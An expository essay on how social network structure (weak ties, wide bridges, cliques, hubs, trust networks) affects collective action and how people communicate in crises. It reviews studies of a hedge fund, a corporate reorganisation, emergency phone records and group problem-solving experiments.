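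Centola and Macy had also tried letting people act below their thresholds, and long ties still hindered the spread. But in their version people reconsidered at every step, so those who had acted on a single prompt often stopped again. The model of Eckles and colleagues requires such reversals to be rare. It therefore matters how easily people can back out, and withdrawing a signature from a published letter is harder than breaking a promise to walk out on Monday. People who joined Centola's forum after one invitation had low return rates, which suggests that early actors can be half-hearted, although none of them had to unregister.

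Wide bridges therefore matter most when hardly anyone will act on one person's example, when people can easily back out, or when there is time for only a few rounds of persuasion. Long ties help most when some people act early and stick to it, and the groups around them have time to grow. There also have to be enough of these ties. In the ring, replacing only a few local ties slowed the spread of the behaviour, because it broke the overlaps without creating enough shortcuts.

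### Knowing that others will act

In these models, somebody acts first and the others watch. But people who plan a joint walkout often have to decide at the same time, before anyone has taken a risk, so they need to know what the others intend. Chwe modelled this problem in a 1996 working paper and published a later version in 1999. Each person wants to take part only if the total number of participants, including herself, reaches her threshold. People learn their contacts' thresholds by talking to them, and they know which of their contacts talk to each other. They act only if they can be sure from this that enough others will act too.

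People who each know enough willing people may still fail to act together. Suppose four engineers are willing to act, but each will do so only if at least three of them act in total. Kim and Max each talk to Lena and Nora, but Kim and Max don't know each other, and neither do Lena and Nora. Kim knows of three willing people, including herself. But Lena doesn't know whether Nora is willing, and Kim doesn't know whether Max is. If Max had told Lena that he would never take part, Lena would know of only two willing people and would not act. Kim can't rule this out, so she can't rely on Lena. The same reasoning applies to Nora, and the other three engineers face similar doubts, so nobody acts.

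If Lena and Nora start talking, all four can act. Kim, Lena and Nora then have common knowledge of their willingness to act, which means they all know one another's thresholds, know that the others know them, and so on. The same is true of Max, Lena and Nora. Staying at home would still be a stable outcome, because nobody wants to act alone, so they also have to expect one another to act. Chwe showed that cliques, groups in which everybody talks to everybody else, form the common knowledge that collective action needs.

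The model also explains why he thought older "bandwagon" models overstate how fragile collective action is. In those models, people join one after another as the crowd grows, and one missing person can keep later people from joining. If all five people in Ada's circle refuse to act unless all five do, nobody will go first. But if each knows that the others are willing, they can start together.

According to Chwe (1999), strong links are better for joint action when thresholds (the number of participants each person needs before joining) are low, and weak links are better when thresholds are high. A rough count shows why this might be so. Suppose everyone has four contacts. In a dense circle, those four also know each other, so after one round of conversations the group of five has common knowledge of its members' willingness to act. That is enough if each person needs three participants.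 If each person needs ten, the group can't act, no matter how close its members are or how often they talk among themselves.

Suppose that none of a person's four contacts know each other, and that each has three further contacts. One round of conversations leaves everybody in Kim's position, unable to act even with a threshold of three. But if people pass on what they have heard, a second round gives each person information on 17 people (herself, her 4 contacts and their 12 further contacts). They will need more rounds to establish who knows what, but at least ten willing people can eventually find each other.

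Chwe's model and Centola and Macy's differ in what passes between people, which is why their results seem to conflict. In Chwe's model, a weak link carries news of how many people are willing, and a high threshold makes that news necessary. In Centola and Macy's, higher thresholds make long ties less useful because only the example of a direct contact counts, so a hundred willing strangers would not persuade Finn. If he mainly fears being one of too few signatories, a trustworthy list of names could be enough. If he doubts the news itself or worries about what his colleagues will think, he needs to hear from people he knows.

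Joint action also depends on where the most committed people are in the network. Chwe found that spreading them out can help, up to a point. If they all belong to one circle, they may have little effect elsewhere, but if each is alone among cautious people, they can't get a group started. Barbera and Jackson (2019) show in *A Model of Protests, Revolution, and Information* that talking to those nearby can help or hurt an uprising, depending partly on people's prior beliefs and how many others they talk to. They also point out that people tend to meet others who share their preferences, which limits what they learn, so Ada can learn little from her enthusiastic friends about whether anyone outside the circle will join.

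The way people communicate can partly make up for a missing tie. If Ada rings her four friends one at a time, each learns that she is willing, but none can be sure what the others said. If all five join one call, everyone hears every answer and knows that the others heard it too. *Rational Ritual* (Chwe, 2001) applies the same idea to public ceremonies, which let people see that others have seen the same thing. A group call takes minutes to arrange, whereas new friendships take months, so it is one of the few improvements people can still make after a warning arrives. The call works only if someone has all the phone numbers and the people on it believe one another.

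### Boston's West End

Granovetter used the case of Boston's West End, a working-class neighbourhood with a large Italian American population, to argue that close ties are not enough to produce joint action against a shared threat. *Weak Ties*, published by e-flux, reports that the studies leading to the neighbourhood's demolition began in 1950 and that the bulldozers arrived in 1957 despite residents' objections. The residents, whom the sociologist Herbert Gans described in *The Urban Villagers*, spent much of their free time in stable groups of relatives and friends, but these groups never combined into an effective resistance.

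Gans attributed the failure to class culture. He thought only middle-class people had enough trust in leaders, and enough practice in working for common goals, to build an effective organisation. Granovetter objected that other working-class neighbourhoods, including Charlestown, also in Boston, had organised successfully against similar threats. He suspected that the West End consisted of cliques with hardly any ties between them. He argued that people are more likely to trust a leader if someone they know can vouch for that leader, and West Enders may have known nobody who could do so for a leader from another clique. Charlestown had many local organisations, and most of its men worked in the area, so they could meet people outside their own group. West Enders joined few organisations and mostly worked elsewhere.

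An obvious objection to this account is that people who live in the same streets all their lives must have plenty of acquaintances. Granovetter agreed, but replied that few of those acquaintances may have been bridges to other cliques. He had no data on who knew whom in the West End and acknowledged that his explanation was speculation.

The later work on thresholds offers another explanation of the same case. After years of planning studies, residents almost certainly knew about the threat. If they would join a campaign only after seeing several others join, a few acquaintances scattered between the cliques would have made little difference. Charlestown's organisations and workplaces probably gave people several overlapping ties to other groups, so its success is at least as good evidence for wide bridges as for weak ties. Gans could also be partly right, since people who are used to organising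 and trust their leaders may join after fewer of their friends have.

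## Whom do people turn to when a shock arrives?

In a crisis, it matters which ties people activate, meaning whom they contact among the people they already know. So far, Eva and her friends have used every tie they had. Under stress, though, Eva might spend the whole weekend talking to Ada and never think of Finn, and the two circles would then be as separate as if she had never met him.

People could reasonably turn to either weak or strong ties when a shock arrives. Acquaintances in other groups are more likely to have heard something new, and new information is most useful when nobody understands what is going on. But a frightened or hurried person may prefer to talk to someone whose judgement they trust and who is sure to answer the phone.

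### Price shocks at a hedge fund

*Social Networks Under Stress* (Romero, Uzzi and Kleinberg, 2016) examines how the staff of a large hedge fund reacted to sudden changes in stock prices. The data include all the instant messages that employees exchanged with one another and with outside contacts in 2010 and 2011, about 22 million messages among 8,646 people, of whom 184 worked for the fund. Employees rather than algorithms made the fund's trades, on average 559 a day. Earlier experiments had found that price movements raise traders' heart rates.

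A stock had a shock if its price rose or fell by more than 5% between the opening and the close of trading, after three days on which it had moved by no more than 5%. For each stock and each day, Romero and colleagues drew a network of the people who had messaged each other about that stock. They measured closure by clustering, the share of a person's contacts who were also in contact with one another. To measure tie strength, they ranked each person's contacts by the number of messages exchanged on earlier days, and counted the day's conversations with contacts in the top tenth. They also calculated the share of conversations that involved someone outside the fund.

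On shock days, clustering was higher, a larger share of conversations were between frequent contacts, and a smaller share involved outsiders. Romero and colleagues call this reaction "turtling up", after a turtle pulling into its shell. The changes were larger when prices moved more, and the direction of the move made little difference. The pattern held when they compared each stock with itself and controlled for the day of the week, the previous two days and overall market volatility. Most of the measures returned to their averages within one or two days.

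The changes in tie strength and outside contact look small in the paper's regressions. If the regressions measure price changes in percentage points, a 5% move went with a fall of about 0.45 percentage points in the share of conversations with outsiders and a rise of about 0.5 points in the share with frequent contacts. If they measure price changes as proportions, which is how the paper defines them, both effects would be a hundred times smaller. The coefficient for clustering is much larger, at 0.159, but the regression table doesn't give the scale, so it is hard to tell how much a shock changed clustering.

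More people also joined the conversation about a stock when its price moved sharply, so the share of outside contacts could fall while their number rose. For example, if 40 of 100 conversations involve outsiders on a quiet day and 39.5% of 130 do on the day of a shock, the number involving outsiders rises to about 51. The staff would then have turned towards one another only in relative terms, while talking to outsiders more than before.

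People who message each other often are also not necessarily close. Two colleagues who follow the same stocks will message each other often, and would be expected to do so when one of those stocks jumps. Comparing each stock with itself should remove some of this effect, but probably not all. Because the data contain only instant messages, an employee who phoned an outside contact about the shock would appear to have turned inward.

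Romero and colleagues did not establish whether closing up helps or harms performance. They classed a purchase as badly timed if the fund paid more than the highest price of the following day, which was true of about 20% of purchases. The shape of the network predicted badly timed trades better than price changes did. The way people talked was therefore related to how well they traded, but this does not show that closed networks did worse. In *Bulls, bears and turtles* (2016), a University of Michigan School of Information article about the study, Romero said that the staff were "probably not gathering new information" when they turned to their closest contacts. That is a reasonable guess, but he and his colleagues had not measured how much new information anyone received.

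In a follow-up, Romero, Uzzi and Kleinberg (2019) took account of people's roles in the fund. When prices jumped, communication within roles increased relative to communication between roles. This could be a problem when understanding a crisis requires combining several kinds of expertise. But specialists may need to work out their own part of the problem before they have anything useful to tell the others, and a day or two of talking mostly among themselves might be a good way to do it.

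### A company reorganisation

People who fear for their jobs seem more inclined to reach out. Romero and colleagues themselves cite experiments in which people facing threatening job changes turned disproportionately to their weak ties and to contacts who were less connected with one another. Srivastava (2012), in *Social Capital Activation during Times of Organizational Change*, studied a real case at InfoCo, his name for an information services company with more than 8,000 employees.

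InfoCo's chief executive reorganised the company in early 2008 with little input from his senior managers. Srivastava obtained 40 weeks of email records for the 114 senior managers based in the United States. Of these managers, 43 got a new boss, 15 moved to another division and 13 left the company. The records included each email's sender, recipients, time and subject line, but not its text. Srivastava counted only emails with a single recipient. He compared the ten most uncertain weeks, from the first details of the new structure to the last appointments and departures, with the calmer weeks before and after.

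During the uncertain weeks, the share of emails sent between departments rose from 43% to 48%. Srivastava estimated that two managers in the same department exchanged 14% fewer messages than in calmer times, while two in different departments exchanged 7% more. The total number of messages hardly changed. So the managers did look beyond their own departments, the opposite of what the hedge fund's staff did.

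The extra messages to other departments seem to have gone mainly to people the sender had already worked with. Srivastava used the company's email distribution lists to estimate which managers belonged to the same work groups, most of which were project teams that drew people from several departments. Messages rose by about 7% between managers who shared many such groups, and fell by 10% between a typical pair. A customer support director told Srivastava about turning to "the people on my teams who I have gone in battle with before".

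A project team with several members from each of two departments is a wide bridge. It gives people contacts in the other department who know one another and whom they have had a chance to judge. The managers at InfoCo may have used these ties because they led to people they trusted who also had news from another part of the company.

In interviews, managers said they wanted to find out what was going to happen and to win support from people who could influence appointments. Their own departments were little help with either. Bosses had instructions not to share information with their staff before the official announcements, and some knew nothing anyway. One manager tried to reach a boss who turned out to be "totally out of the loop" and later lost his job. Managers turned to other departments partly because colleagues in their own could not or would not talk.

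People also looked for contacts who resembled them. Messages between two women rose by 9%, while those between two men fell by 1%. Srivastava found no significant change in messages between people of different ethnicities, but 84% of the managers were white, so the study could easily have missed one. These effects were temporary, as at the hedge fund, but here they lasted for weeks.

The managers already knew one another through the company's senior leadership group, and Srivastava had no emails to people outside the company. His results therefore concern how people choose between colleagues. Someone who wrote to another department was not necessarily using a weak tie. He also found that managers who wrote more than expected to other departments were less likely to have left InfoCo 14 months after the reorganisation. Reaching out may have protected them, but people with poor prospects at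 the company, or with a better job lined up elsewhere, may have had less reason to write.

Srivastava also ran two experiments on uncertain situations at work, one with 158 executives of a large health care organisation and one with 129 employees of smaller establishments. In both, people turned to more contacts when the uncertainty involved a possible loss than when it involved a possible gain. The executives also turned to a larger proportion of contacts in distant parts of the organisation when they faced a loss. Neither experiment supported the threat-rigidity theory that people under threat narrow their attention and fall back on what they know. So a threat does not always make people turn to fewer contacts, at least when they have time to think about whom to approach.

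### Phone calls after bombings and other emergencies

In *Collective response of human populations to large-scale emergencies*, Bagrow, Wang and Barabási (2011) used the records of a mobile phone company with about ten million customers in one western European country. They identified eight emergencies from news reports: a bombing, a plane crash, an earthquake, a blackout, three storms, and a sonic boom that people mistook for an explosion. They compared these with eight concerts and festivals, which also make people use their phones more than usual.

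Calls and texts near the bombing, the earthquake and the blackout rose almost immediately, then began to fall at once and returned to normal within hours. They built up gradually at concerts and festivals. Most of the increase in an emergency came from people who would not normally have used their phones at that time. After the bombing, the number of people making calls in the area rose by 232%, while calls per caller rose by only 36%.

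Bagrow and colleagues looked at the first call each person near an event made, and checked whether the caller and recipient had been in phone contact during the previous three months. In all eight emergencies, people were more likely than usual to call someone they had recently been in phone contact with. At many of the concerts and festivals, they were slightly less likely to do so.

In these records, people made fewer of their first calls after the shock to numbers with which they'd had no calls in the previous three months. Dormant ties, relationships that have lapsed but could be revived, would usually fall into this group, so the records give little support to the hope that alarmed people will call acquaintances they haven't spoken to for years. People may have turned to dormant ties later in the day, since the measure covers only the first call. It also doesn't distinguish a spouse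 from someone who called once about a repair, so it shows that people relied on recent contacts but not that those contacts were close.

### How far the news travelled

To trace how far the calls spread, Bagrow and colleagues then put everyone who made calls near the event in one group, the people this group called in a second, the people the second group called in a third, and so on. After the bombing, calling was unusually high up to three steps from the people at the scene, and up to two steps after the plane crash. The earthquake and the blackout, which were less dangerous, had little effect beyond the immediate contacts of those affected, and the concerts and festivals had almost none.

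Raw counts of the people in these chains can be misleading. The bombing's chains started with 750 people and reached 5,099, while those of one concert started with 5,134 and reached 81,125. But the unusual activity lasted nine hours for that concert and two for the bombing, and phone calls form long chains on ordinary days too. Bagrow and colleagues therefore compared each group's calls with its own normal level. They concluded that people three or even four steps from an eyewitness can learn of an emergency within minutes. The timing of the calls fits this conclusion, but the records don't include what anyone said.

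*Information spreading during emergencies and anomalous events* (Bagrow, 2017) reports that after the bombing, the peak in calls moved outward from group to group over about 20 minutes. There was no such order after the plane crash, possibly because the news media were already covering it and friends and relatives knew who was travelling that day.

Many of the people who got a call from the scene called back. *Quantifying Information Flow During Emergencies*, by Gao, Song and colleagues, divides the calls that these people made into three groups. According to iRevolutions, a blog that summarised the study, 25% went back to someone at the scene, 70% went to new people, and 5% went to others who had also heard from the scene. Calls to new people are common on any day, though, and the sudden increase after the bombing, the plane crash and the sonic boom came mainly from calling back. Gao and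 colleagues point out that this limits how far the news spreads.

One possible explanation is that people at the scene had rung the friends who always return their calls. To check this, Gao and colleagues measured how evenly calls ran in both directions between each pair, and compared the result with five normal days. Calls were more balanced than normal by about 1.8 standard deviations for the bombing, 3 for the plane crash and 6 for the sonic boom. This suggests that people changed their behaviour, although five days are few for estimating a standard deviation and the bombing result is fairly weak. After the earthquake and the blackout, the change was within the normal range.

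Calling back is understandable. Someone whose sister has just rung from the site of a bombing wants to know that she is still all right, and may have no interest in telling acquaintances across town. If Eva rang Ada with alarming news, Ada might likewise spend the next hour on the phone to Eva. The conversation could comfort them both and might help them decide what to do, but Finn would not hear the news any sooner.

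More surprisingly, the people who had heard from the scene made few calls to one another. We would expect people in a dense circle to compare notes, and Gao and colleagues also found the low number unexpected. But they grouped together everyone who had heard from anybody at the scene. Most of these people presumably didn't know each other, so the 5% may not mean much for a circle of friends.

Public media can change the direction in which news travels. After the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, Bagrow looked at Twitter users who had posted from within three kilometres of the explosions. Other people's mentions of these users rose sharply before the users' own posts did, so the news did not spread outward from them as it had through the phone calls in Europe. Bagrow thinks people at the scene probably phoned someone first and turned to social media later. A few hours later, one of these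 users reported seeing the police arrest someone, though the arrest turned out to be unrelated to the attack. So many people repeated the message that mentions rose higher than they had just after the explosions.

### Warnings before the event

In one emergency in the phone records, the authorities evacuated part of a city about an hour before an explosion. During the evacuation, calls increased only among the people there and the contacts they rang. The increase reached a third group only after the explosion. Bagrow and colleagues concluded that people tend to react to emergencies rather than act ahead of them, and that only a real emergency sets off a chain of calls that spreads the news effectively.

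This is a single case, and many of the people who had to leave may have thought it was a routine precaution. Still, it suggests that the studies of bombings and crashes may overstate how far an early warning would spread. If Eva tells her friends about something alarming that might happen next month, they may discuss it with her at length but call nobody else.

### Closing up or reaching out

These studies differ in too many ways to be sure what caused the different reactions. The most plausible explanation is that people turn to whoever can give them what they need. After a bombing, they want to know whether particular people are safe, which only those people or someone near them can confirm. When a stock falls by 8%, a hedge fund employee needs to decide what to do about it, probably together with the colleagues who know the stock. InfoCo's managers needed information and support that their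 own departments could not provide, so they looked elsewhere.

Time probably matters too. It takes longer to think of a distant contact, explain the situation and judge the answer than to ask a colleague who already knows the background. The managers at InfoCo had ten weeks to do this, whereas the hedge fund's conversations were back to normal after a day or two and the phone calls after a few hours. People may therefore turn to close contacts in the first hours of a crisis and to distant ones only later, but this is a guess, because none of these studies followed the same people through both stages.

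Secrecy rules can push people towards contacts outside their own group or away from them. At InfoCo, the rules stopped managers from discussing the situation with their own staff, so the staff turned to other departments. A company that forbids employees to discuss an incident with outsiders would presumably push them towards colleagues instead, even if they have many friends outside the company.

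### Having a wide network and using it

Most network studies record which ties people have, but a wide network is of little use to people who don't think of it at the right moment. InfoCo's managers all knew the other members of the senior leadership group, and many had worked with people all over the company. Yet the 13 managers who gave names in Srivastava's interviews listed an average of only 5.3 people they had contacted during the reorganisation. They had probably forgotten some by then, but this is still a tiny share of the people they could have asked.

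Srivastava gives several reasons why people leave useful ties unused. They may dislike the other person or not trust them enough. They may also forget the relationship, and so never consider calling. On this last point he cites Smith, Menon and Thompson (2012), who studied how people recall their networks.

For this reason, one tie that a person will use can be worth more than many that she probably won't. Suppose Eva knows ten people in other circles and, under stress, has a 5% chance of thinking of and calling each one. If these chances are independent, the probability that she calls at least one of them is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If she knows only Finn but has a 50% chance of calling him, she is more likely to call someone. In practice, the chances are probably not independent, because a person too shaken to think of one acquaintance will probably not think of the others either. This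 makes the ten ties worth even less.

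## Do people and groups with more outside ties cope better in a crisis?

People under threat often turn to those they already trust, so a group may cope better if some of those trusted people belong to other groups. Krackhardt and Stern (1988) made this argument about organisations in *Informal Networks and Organizational Crises* and ran an experiment that is probably the closest thing to a direct test of it.

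### Friendships across units

In ordinary times, an organisation's units, such as engineering and sales, can follow set procedures and need little goodwill from one another. A crisis tends to require cooperation that no procedure covers, just when each unit has reason to withdraw and protect its own people. Engineers who know the sales staff only by name may suspect them of hiding bad news or shifting the blame. An engineer with a close friend in sales can ask what is going on there and tell her colleagues whether to believe the answer.

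Krackhardt and Stern argued that organisations respond to crises more effectively than most if their informal ties cross the formal units. They also thought that this structure does not arise naturally, so somebody has to design it consciously and carefully. That seems plausible, because people mostly befriend those they see every day, such as colleagues in their own unit. Twenty years later, in *Organizational Crises*, Kilduff and Krackhardt (2008) noted that people who change departments during their careers connect units that may have had no link before, but only haphazardly. They thought that networks that nobody designs form in ways that are suboptimal or even dysfunctional for the organisation.

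In a 1988 simulation experiment, Krackhardt and Stern put organisations through a crisis, comparing those whose friendships crossed units with those whose friendships lay mostly within them. Over six trials, they found significant support for the one proposition they tested in that paper, out of four they had derived from their theory.

Six trials are very few. Suppose a researcher counts which kind of organisation does better in each trial. If the two kinds are equally good, the chance that the cross-unit kind does better in all six is 1/64, or 1.6%. The chance that it does better in at least five is 7/64, or 11%, which most researchers would not call significant. On this test, one different result would have been enough to change the conclusion. A significant result from so few trials suggests that the effect was fairly consistent, but it doesn't show precisely how large the effect was.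 The crises were also simulated, so nobody's real job was at risk.

The cause of the difference is also somewhat uncertain. If the friendships are fixed and only people's assignment to units can change, more friendships across units mean fewer within them. Organisations with more outside friendships might therefore cope better because friends link the units, or because no unit is close-knit enough to become a faction. Only the first explanation would suggest that a community could benefit from making new friends elsewhere while keeping its old ones.

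The experiment favours connections between groups, but it doesn't support weak ties, because the ties Krackhardt and Stern had in mind were friendships. In Granovetter's terms, these were strong bridges, or parts of wide ones, which should be rare according to his theory. The two arguments are compatible. If strong ties between groups seldom form by themselves, an organisation that wants them has to help create them. The experiment did not compare friendships across units with acquaintances across units, so it doesn't show how much worse acquaintances would have done.

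### Counting outside ties

Krackhardt and Stern also proposed a simple measure of how far a group's ties point outwards, the E-I index. According to *Krackhardt's EI-index*, an online guide to the measure, it is the number of external ties minus the number of internal ties, divided by the total:

(E − I) / (E + I)

A unit with 4 ties to outsiders and 12 among its own members has an index of (4 − 12)/16, or −0.5. The index is −1 if all ties are internal and +1 if all are external. Researchers can calculate it for a whole network, a group or one person. The two circles of five have 20 ties inside them and one between them, so the whole network scores −0.90. Ada, who knows nobody outside her circle, scores −1. Eva has four friends inside and one acquaintance outside, so she scores −0.6.

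The size of the groups affects these numbers. If the ten people chose their contacts without regard to circles, they would have 25 possible ties across the circles and 20 within them, and the index would be about +0.11. If the same ten people were in five pairs and still chose without regard to group, there would be 40 possible outside ties and only 5 inside ones, and the index would be +0.78. A small team may therefore seem more outward-looking than a large department even if its members are no more interested in outsiders.

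The index also doesn't measure where the outside ties lead. A network with three ties between the two circles always scores −0.74, but whether the open letter gets through the second circle depends on whom those ties connect. Unless researchers count only friendships, a business card also counts as much as an old friend. If Dan collected ten cards at a conference, his score would rise from −1 to +0.43, but nothing in Krackhardt and Stern's argument suggests that the cards would help him on a Friday night.

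### Teams that can share but hold back

Ties between groups help little if the groups don't share what they know. *Identity Asymmetries* describes an experiment in which 84 teams of five people, grouped into 21 systems of four teams, played a computer strategy game. The teams had to do well both separately and together. The experimenters led some teams to identify mainly with their own team and others with the whole system.

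Teams that identified with the system shared information equally with all the other teams. Teams that identified with themselves shared less with system-minded teams than with other self-minded ones, so the most generous teams got less back. A second study, which used written scenarios, found that people focused on their own team deal with other teams for what they can get from them. Perhaps such a team sees no need to give information to a partner that will share anyway, and saves it for teams that expect something in return.

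The systems whose teams shared more information also tended to perform better together. This fits the idea that outside contact helps, but the experimenters assigned the teams' loyalties, not how much they shared, so teams that were better at the game may have had more time to talk to others, or more to tell them. The uneven sharing is probably the more useful result for crisis planning. A safety researcher who sees herself as part of one large effort may have a contact in a company or a ministry who thinks mainly of his own organisation. Each might count the other as an outside tie, even though most of the information flows in one direction.

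### A murder mystery with a false lead

More contact can also do harm if the first reports are wrong. In many crises the early story changes, and people who have settled on it together have to give it up. *The Benefits of Network Centralization for Collective Intelligence in Exploration/Exploitation Problems* (Shore, Bernstein and Jang, 2019) describes an experiment on this problem. The researchers recruited 1,620 people through Amazon's online labour market, Mechanical Turk, and put them in groups of nine to solve a fictional murder in 15 minutes.

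At the start, everyone learned that the victim had died unexpectedly after dinner at a café. Participants could find more clues by typing names and places into a search bar. They could send these clues and messages to the people they had ties to, and see which suspect each of those people currently favoured and how confidently. The early clues repeatedly pointed to one suspect, who had a motive but was innocent. After five minutes, new clues became available that were enough, with some work, to rule him out and identify the murderer. After ten minutes, everyone received a message that plainly ruled him out.

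Most people were slow to change their minds. Between the fifth and tenth minutes, a majority named the innocent suspect and fewer than 10% named the murderer, even though it was possible to work out the answer. Many changed to the right answer after the last message, but a sizeable minority were still wrong at the end.

Shore and colleagues randomly assigned people to positions in six kinds of network and ran 30 groups of each. In the hub-and-spoke network, one person had ties to the other eight, who had no ties to one another. The core-periphery network had a small central group instead of a single hub. In the clique, all nine people had ties to one another. The locally clustered network had three close teams of three, with some links between them. The last two were core-periphery networks with mostly one-way ties. In one, the core could influence the others but saw little of what they thought,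 while in the other, the core could see what the others thought but had little influence on them.

For comparison, Shore and colleagues also assembled artificial groups from people who had received nothing from anyone else. The number of people in each group of nine who ended with the right answer was as follows.

| Network | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Hub-and-spoke | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Core-periphery | 4.4 | 4 |
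| Core-periphery, core mostly receives | 4.0 | 4 |
| Clique | 3.5 | 1 |
| Three linked teams | 3.2 | 3 |
| People who received nothing | 3.2 | 3 |
| Core-periphery, core mostly sends | 3.1 | 2.5 |

The clique's results varied the most. In half of its trials, no more than one person in nine had the right answer, while in others nearly everyone did. People who can all see one another's answers tend to settle on the same answer, whether or not it is right. The hub-and-spoke network did about as well as the clique in good trials and much better in bad ones. The difference between their averages was only marginally significant (p < 0.1), so the experiment gives better evidence that a hub prevents very poor results than that it raises the typical result. The hub-and-spoke network did not do significantly better than the core-periphery network.

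The result for the three linked teams is discouraging for a community made up of small trusted circles. On average, they did no better than people who had received nothing from anyone, so merely having ties to other teams did not help them adapt. Their ties may have been enough to keep each team attached to its first answer but too few to carry a better answer from one team to the next.

The number of ties can't explain the ranking either. The clique had 36 ties and the hub-and-spoke network only eight, the fewest that can connect nine people.

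### Why the hub did well

In the hub-and-spoke network, each of the eight outer people could see only one other person's answer. They were therefore more likely than people in other positions to choose an answer that none of their contacts had chosen, and less likely to follow their contacts when those contacts all agreed. This made them useful to the hub. If each of the eight independently has a 20% chance of noticing that the evidence has changed, the chance that at least two notice is about 50%. If they all copied one another, it would be only 20%, because either all eight would notice or none would.

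Shore and colleagues found that people at the centre often had a contact with the right answer while they were still wrong. They were more likely to be right once more than one outer person was right. This resembles Centola and Macy's complex contagion, with a threshold of about two, except that here each additional person may provide real evidence because they reached the answer separately. Once the person at the centre changed their answer, all eight of the others could see the new one.

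Results from the one-way networks suggest that listening matters more than influence. When the core mostly sent out its opinions, an average of 3.1 people were right, significantly fewer than in the two-way version. When it mostly received opinions, the average was 4.0. Someone whom everybody follows but who hears little from others can keep a whole group wrong. Shore and colleagues warn that traditional bureaucracies often work this way, and that people who follow others on social media form similar one-way ties.

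Burt had emphasised what a broker gains from gaps between contacts. In these results the whole group gained, because people who could not talk to one another were slower to agree on the wrong suspect. By contrast, Li and colleagues (2024) propose in *Leadership in a Crisis* that, inside organisations, leaders who close gaps between people build more cohesive and efficient communication networks in a crisis than leaders who create them. Both could be right about different stages. People may judge an uncertain report better if they first look at it separately, but once they have a plan, they need to be able to talk to one another to carry it out.

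Shore and colleagues limit their claim to problems in which people must abandon one answer for a very different one. They review earlier research on three other kinds of task. Coordination, such as sending ambulances to different accidents rather than all to the same one, is easier when all information passes through one person who knows where everyone is. People under time pressure also tend to form more centralised networks on their own. But when a group is averaging many independent guesses, a central person can pull everyone towards a poor guess. And when people have to combine specialised knowledge, the central person becomes a bottleneck. A serious crisis is likely to involve all of these tasks, sometimes on the same day.

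The experiment is large and well controlled, but it leaves out much of what makes a crisis hard. The participants were strangers who had no reason to deceive one another, and their pay depended on how long they had the right answer entered. Nobody risked anything for a belief. Perhaps most importantly, every participant could search for the clues without anyone's help, so ties mainly affected how people judged information. When a company's employees know something that outsiders can't look up, a person with no tie to them can't find it out by reasoning better.

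### When each person holds part of the answer

In *ELICIT*, a game about military intelligence, players act as analysts who must work out who will carry out a fictional terrorist attack, what the target is, and where and when it will happen. Each player receives two clues at the start, a third after five minutes and a fourth after ten. No player has enough clues to solve the problem alone, so they must rely on one another for facts. The group cannot solve it until everyone has received the fourth clue.

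*Trust-Mistrust as a Design Contingency* (Powley and Nissen, 2009) used the game to study whether trust makes a group perform better under different forms of organisation. The 136 players, in eight groups of 17, were graduate students, mostly military officers and government employees, some of whom had worked in intelligence. Some groups had a rigid three-level hierarchy with a senior leader at the top, and others had a flexible organisation.

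To create trust, Powley and Nissen told players that they were well qualified for the task and that people in their community shared information freely. Players in the mistrust condition heard that others often withheld information and that some took pride in spreading falsehoods. The experimenters also warned them to "be wary of moles and free-riders".

Powley and Nissen expected high trust to improve performance in both rigid and flexible organisations, and flexible organisations to perform better at any level of trust. They describe their results as mixed. The effect of trust depended strongly on the organisation's design, and vice versa. High trust was not always necessary for good performance, or enough to produce it. They also found that rigid hierarchies performed substantially worse because they kept people from using the trust they had.

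In the murder mystery, by contrast, the most centralised network did best. The tasks may explain most of the difference. In the mystery, people agreed too soon on what they had all found, so it helped to keep them apart. In ELICIT, they could find nothing out without one another's clues, so every barrier between them slowed the work. The structures also differ. A hub hears from everyone directly, but in a hierarchy of several levels, a clue from the bottom has to pass through more than one person, and any of them might fail to see why it matters.

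In the Friday night example, Ada and her friends may face either problem. If a document has leaked and all ten people can read it, they should form their own opinions before comparing them. If Ada knows the date of an event and Finn's friend Gita knows the place, they should talk at once.

The ELICIT result can't support firm conclusions, though. The experiment had only eight groups, two for each of the four combinations of trust and design. The trust also came from a few paragraphs of instructions, which is very different from the trust between people who have helped each other through earlier trouble. The players already knew one another as students, but during the game they used pseudonyms that they were not allowed to reveal, so nobody could seek out a friend or decide to believe a surprising clue because of who had sent it. We can learn something from the experiment about general suspicion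 in a group, but very little about strong ties.

Mistrust may sometimes be useful. Players who expect false information may check reports more carefully, as the MIT team did when rival teams sent it false balloon sightings. But in the game, this caution could also have led players to ignore accurate clues.

### Ties for advice and ties for trust

Some ties may be useless in a crisis. Krackhardt and Hanson (1993), in *Informal Networks*, distinguish three networks inside a company. The communication network links people who regularly talk about work, the advice network shows whom people depend on to solve technical problems, and the trust network links those who share delicate political information and back one another in a crisis. They map the trust network by asking questions such as whom an employee would recruit to support an unpopular proposal.

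They illustrate the difference with a computer company, which they studied as consultants and describe under fictional names. Its chief executive, David Leers, wanted to put more money into divisions he had neglected. Staff in field design, the division that brought in the most revenue, worried about losing their privileged position, and Leers feared some would leave. So he set up a task force with members from every division to plan the company's direction, and chose Tom Harris from field design to lead it. Harris was an obvious choice because many employees relied on him for technical advice.

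Within two months the task force was deadlocked, as each member defended their own division. A map of the company's networks showed that Harris was central in the advice network but had a trust tie with only one colleague. People believed what he told them about computers, but they did not expect him to take their ideas seriously or look after their interests. Leers appointed Bill Benson to lead the group alongside Harris. Benson was central in the trust network and already worked well with Harris. Within three weeks, members were talking more openly and had begun to give up their fixed positions. Over the next two months, they made significant progress on a plan.

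This is two consultants' account of a client, and a deadlocked committee is at most a mild crisis. Benson may also have been a better chairman for reasons unrelated to his place in the network, and two leaders may have got more done than one. Still, the distinction helps interpret the other evidence. The task force had a member from every division, so on paper it had all the outside ties it needed. Harris could reach everyone in the room, and they respected his expertise, but he apparently lacked the kind of relationship in which people would make concessions because they trusted him to treat them fairly.

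In a crisis, a respected expert whose papers are widely read can spread a warning to many people and have them accept it as technically sound. But those people may well be unwilling to put their own organisation at a disadvantage because she asks them to. A less famous person whom they trust might have more success.

Krackhardt and Hanson also studied 24 branches of a bank whose managers had orders to communicate more. The most profitable branches did not have more communication ties than the rest. But branches where people at all levels talked in both directions were 70% more profitable than those where communication between superiors and staff ran only one way. In one branch with poor communication, many tellers reported talking to their supervisor about work every day, while she reported talking to only half of them. The tellers complained that information went up to her but did not come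 back down.

Profits depend on more than conversation, and a well-run branch may have both higher profits and friendlier managers. Still, the pattern resembles the murder mystery result, where a centre that only sent or only received did worse than one that did both.

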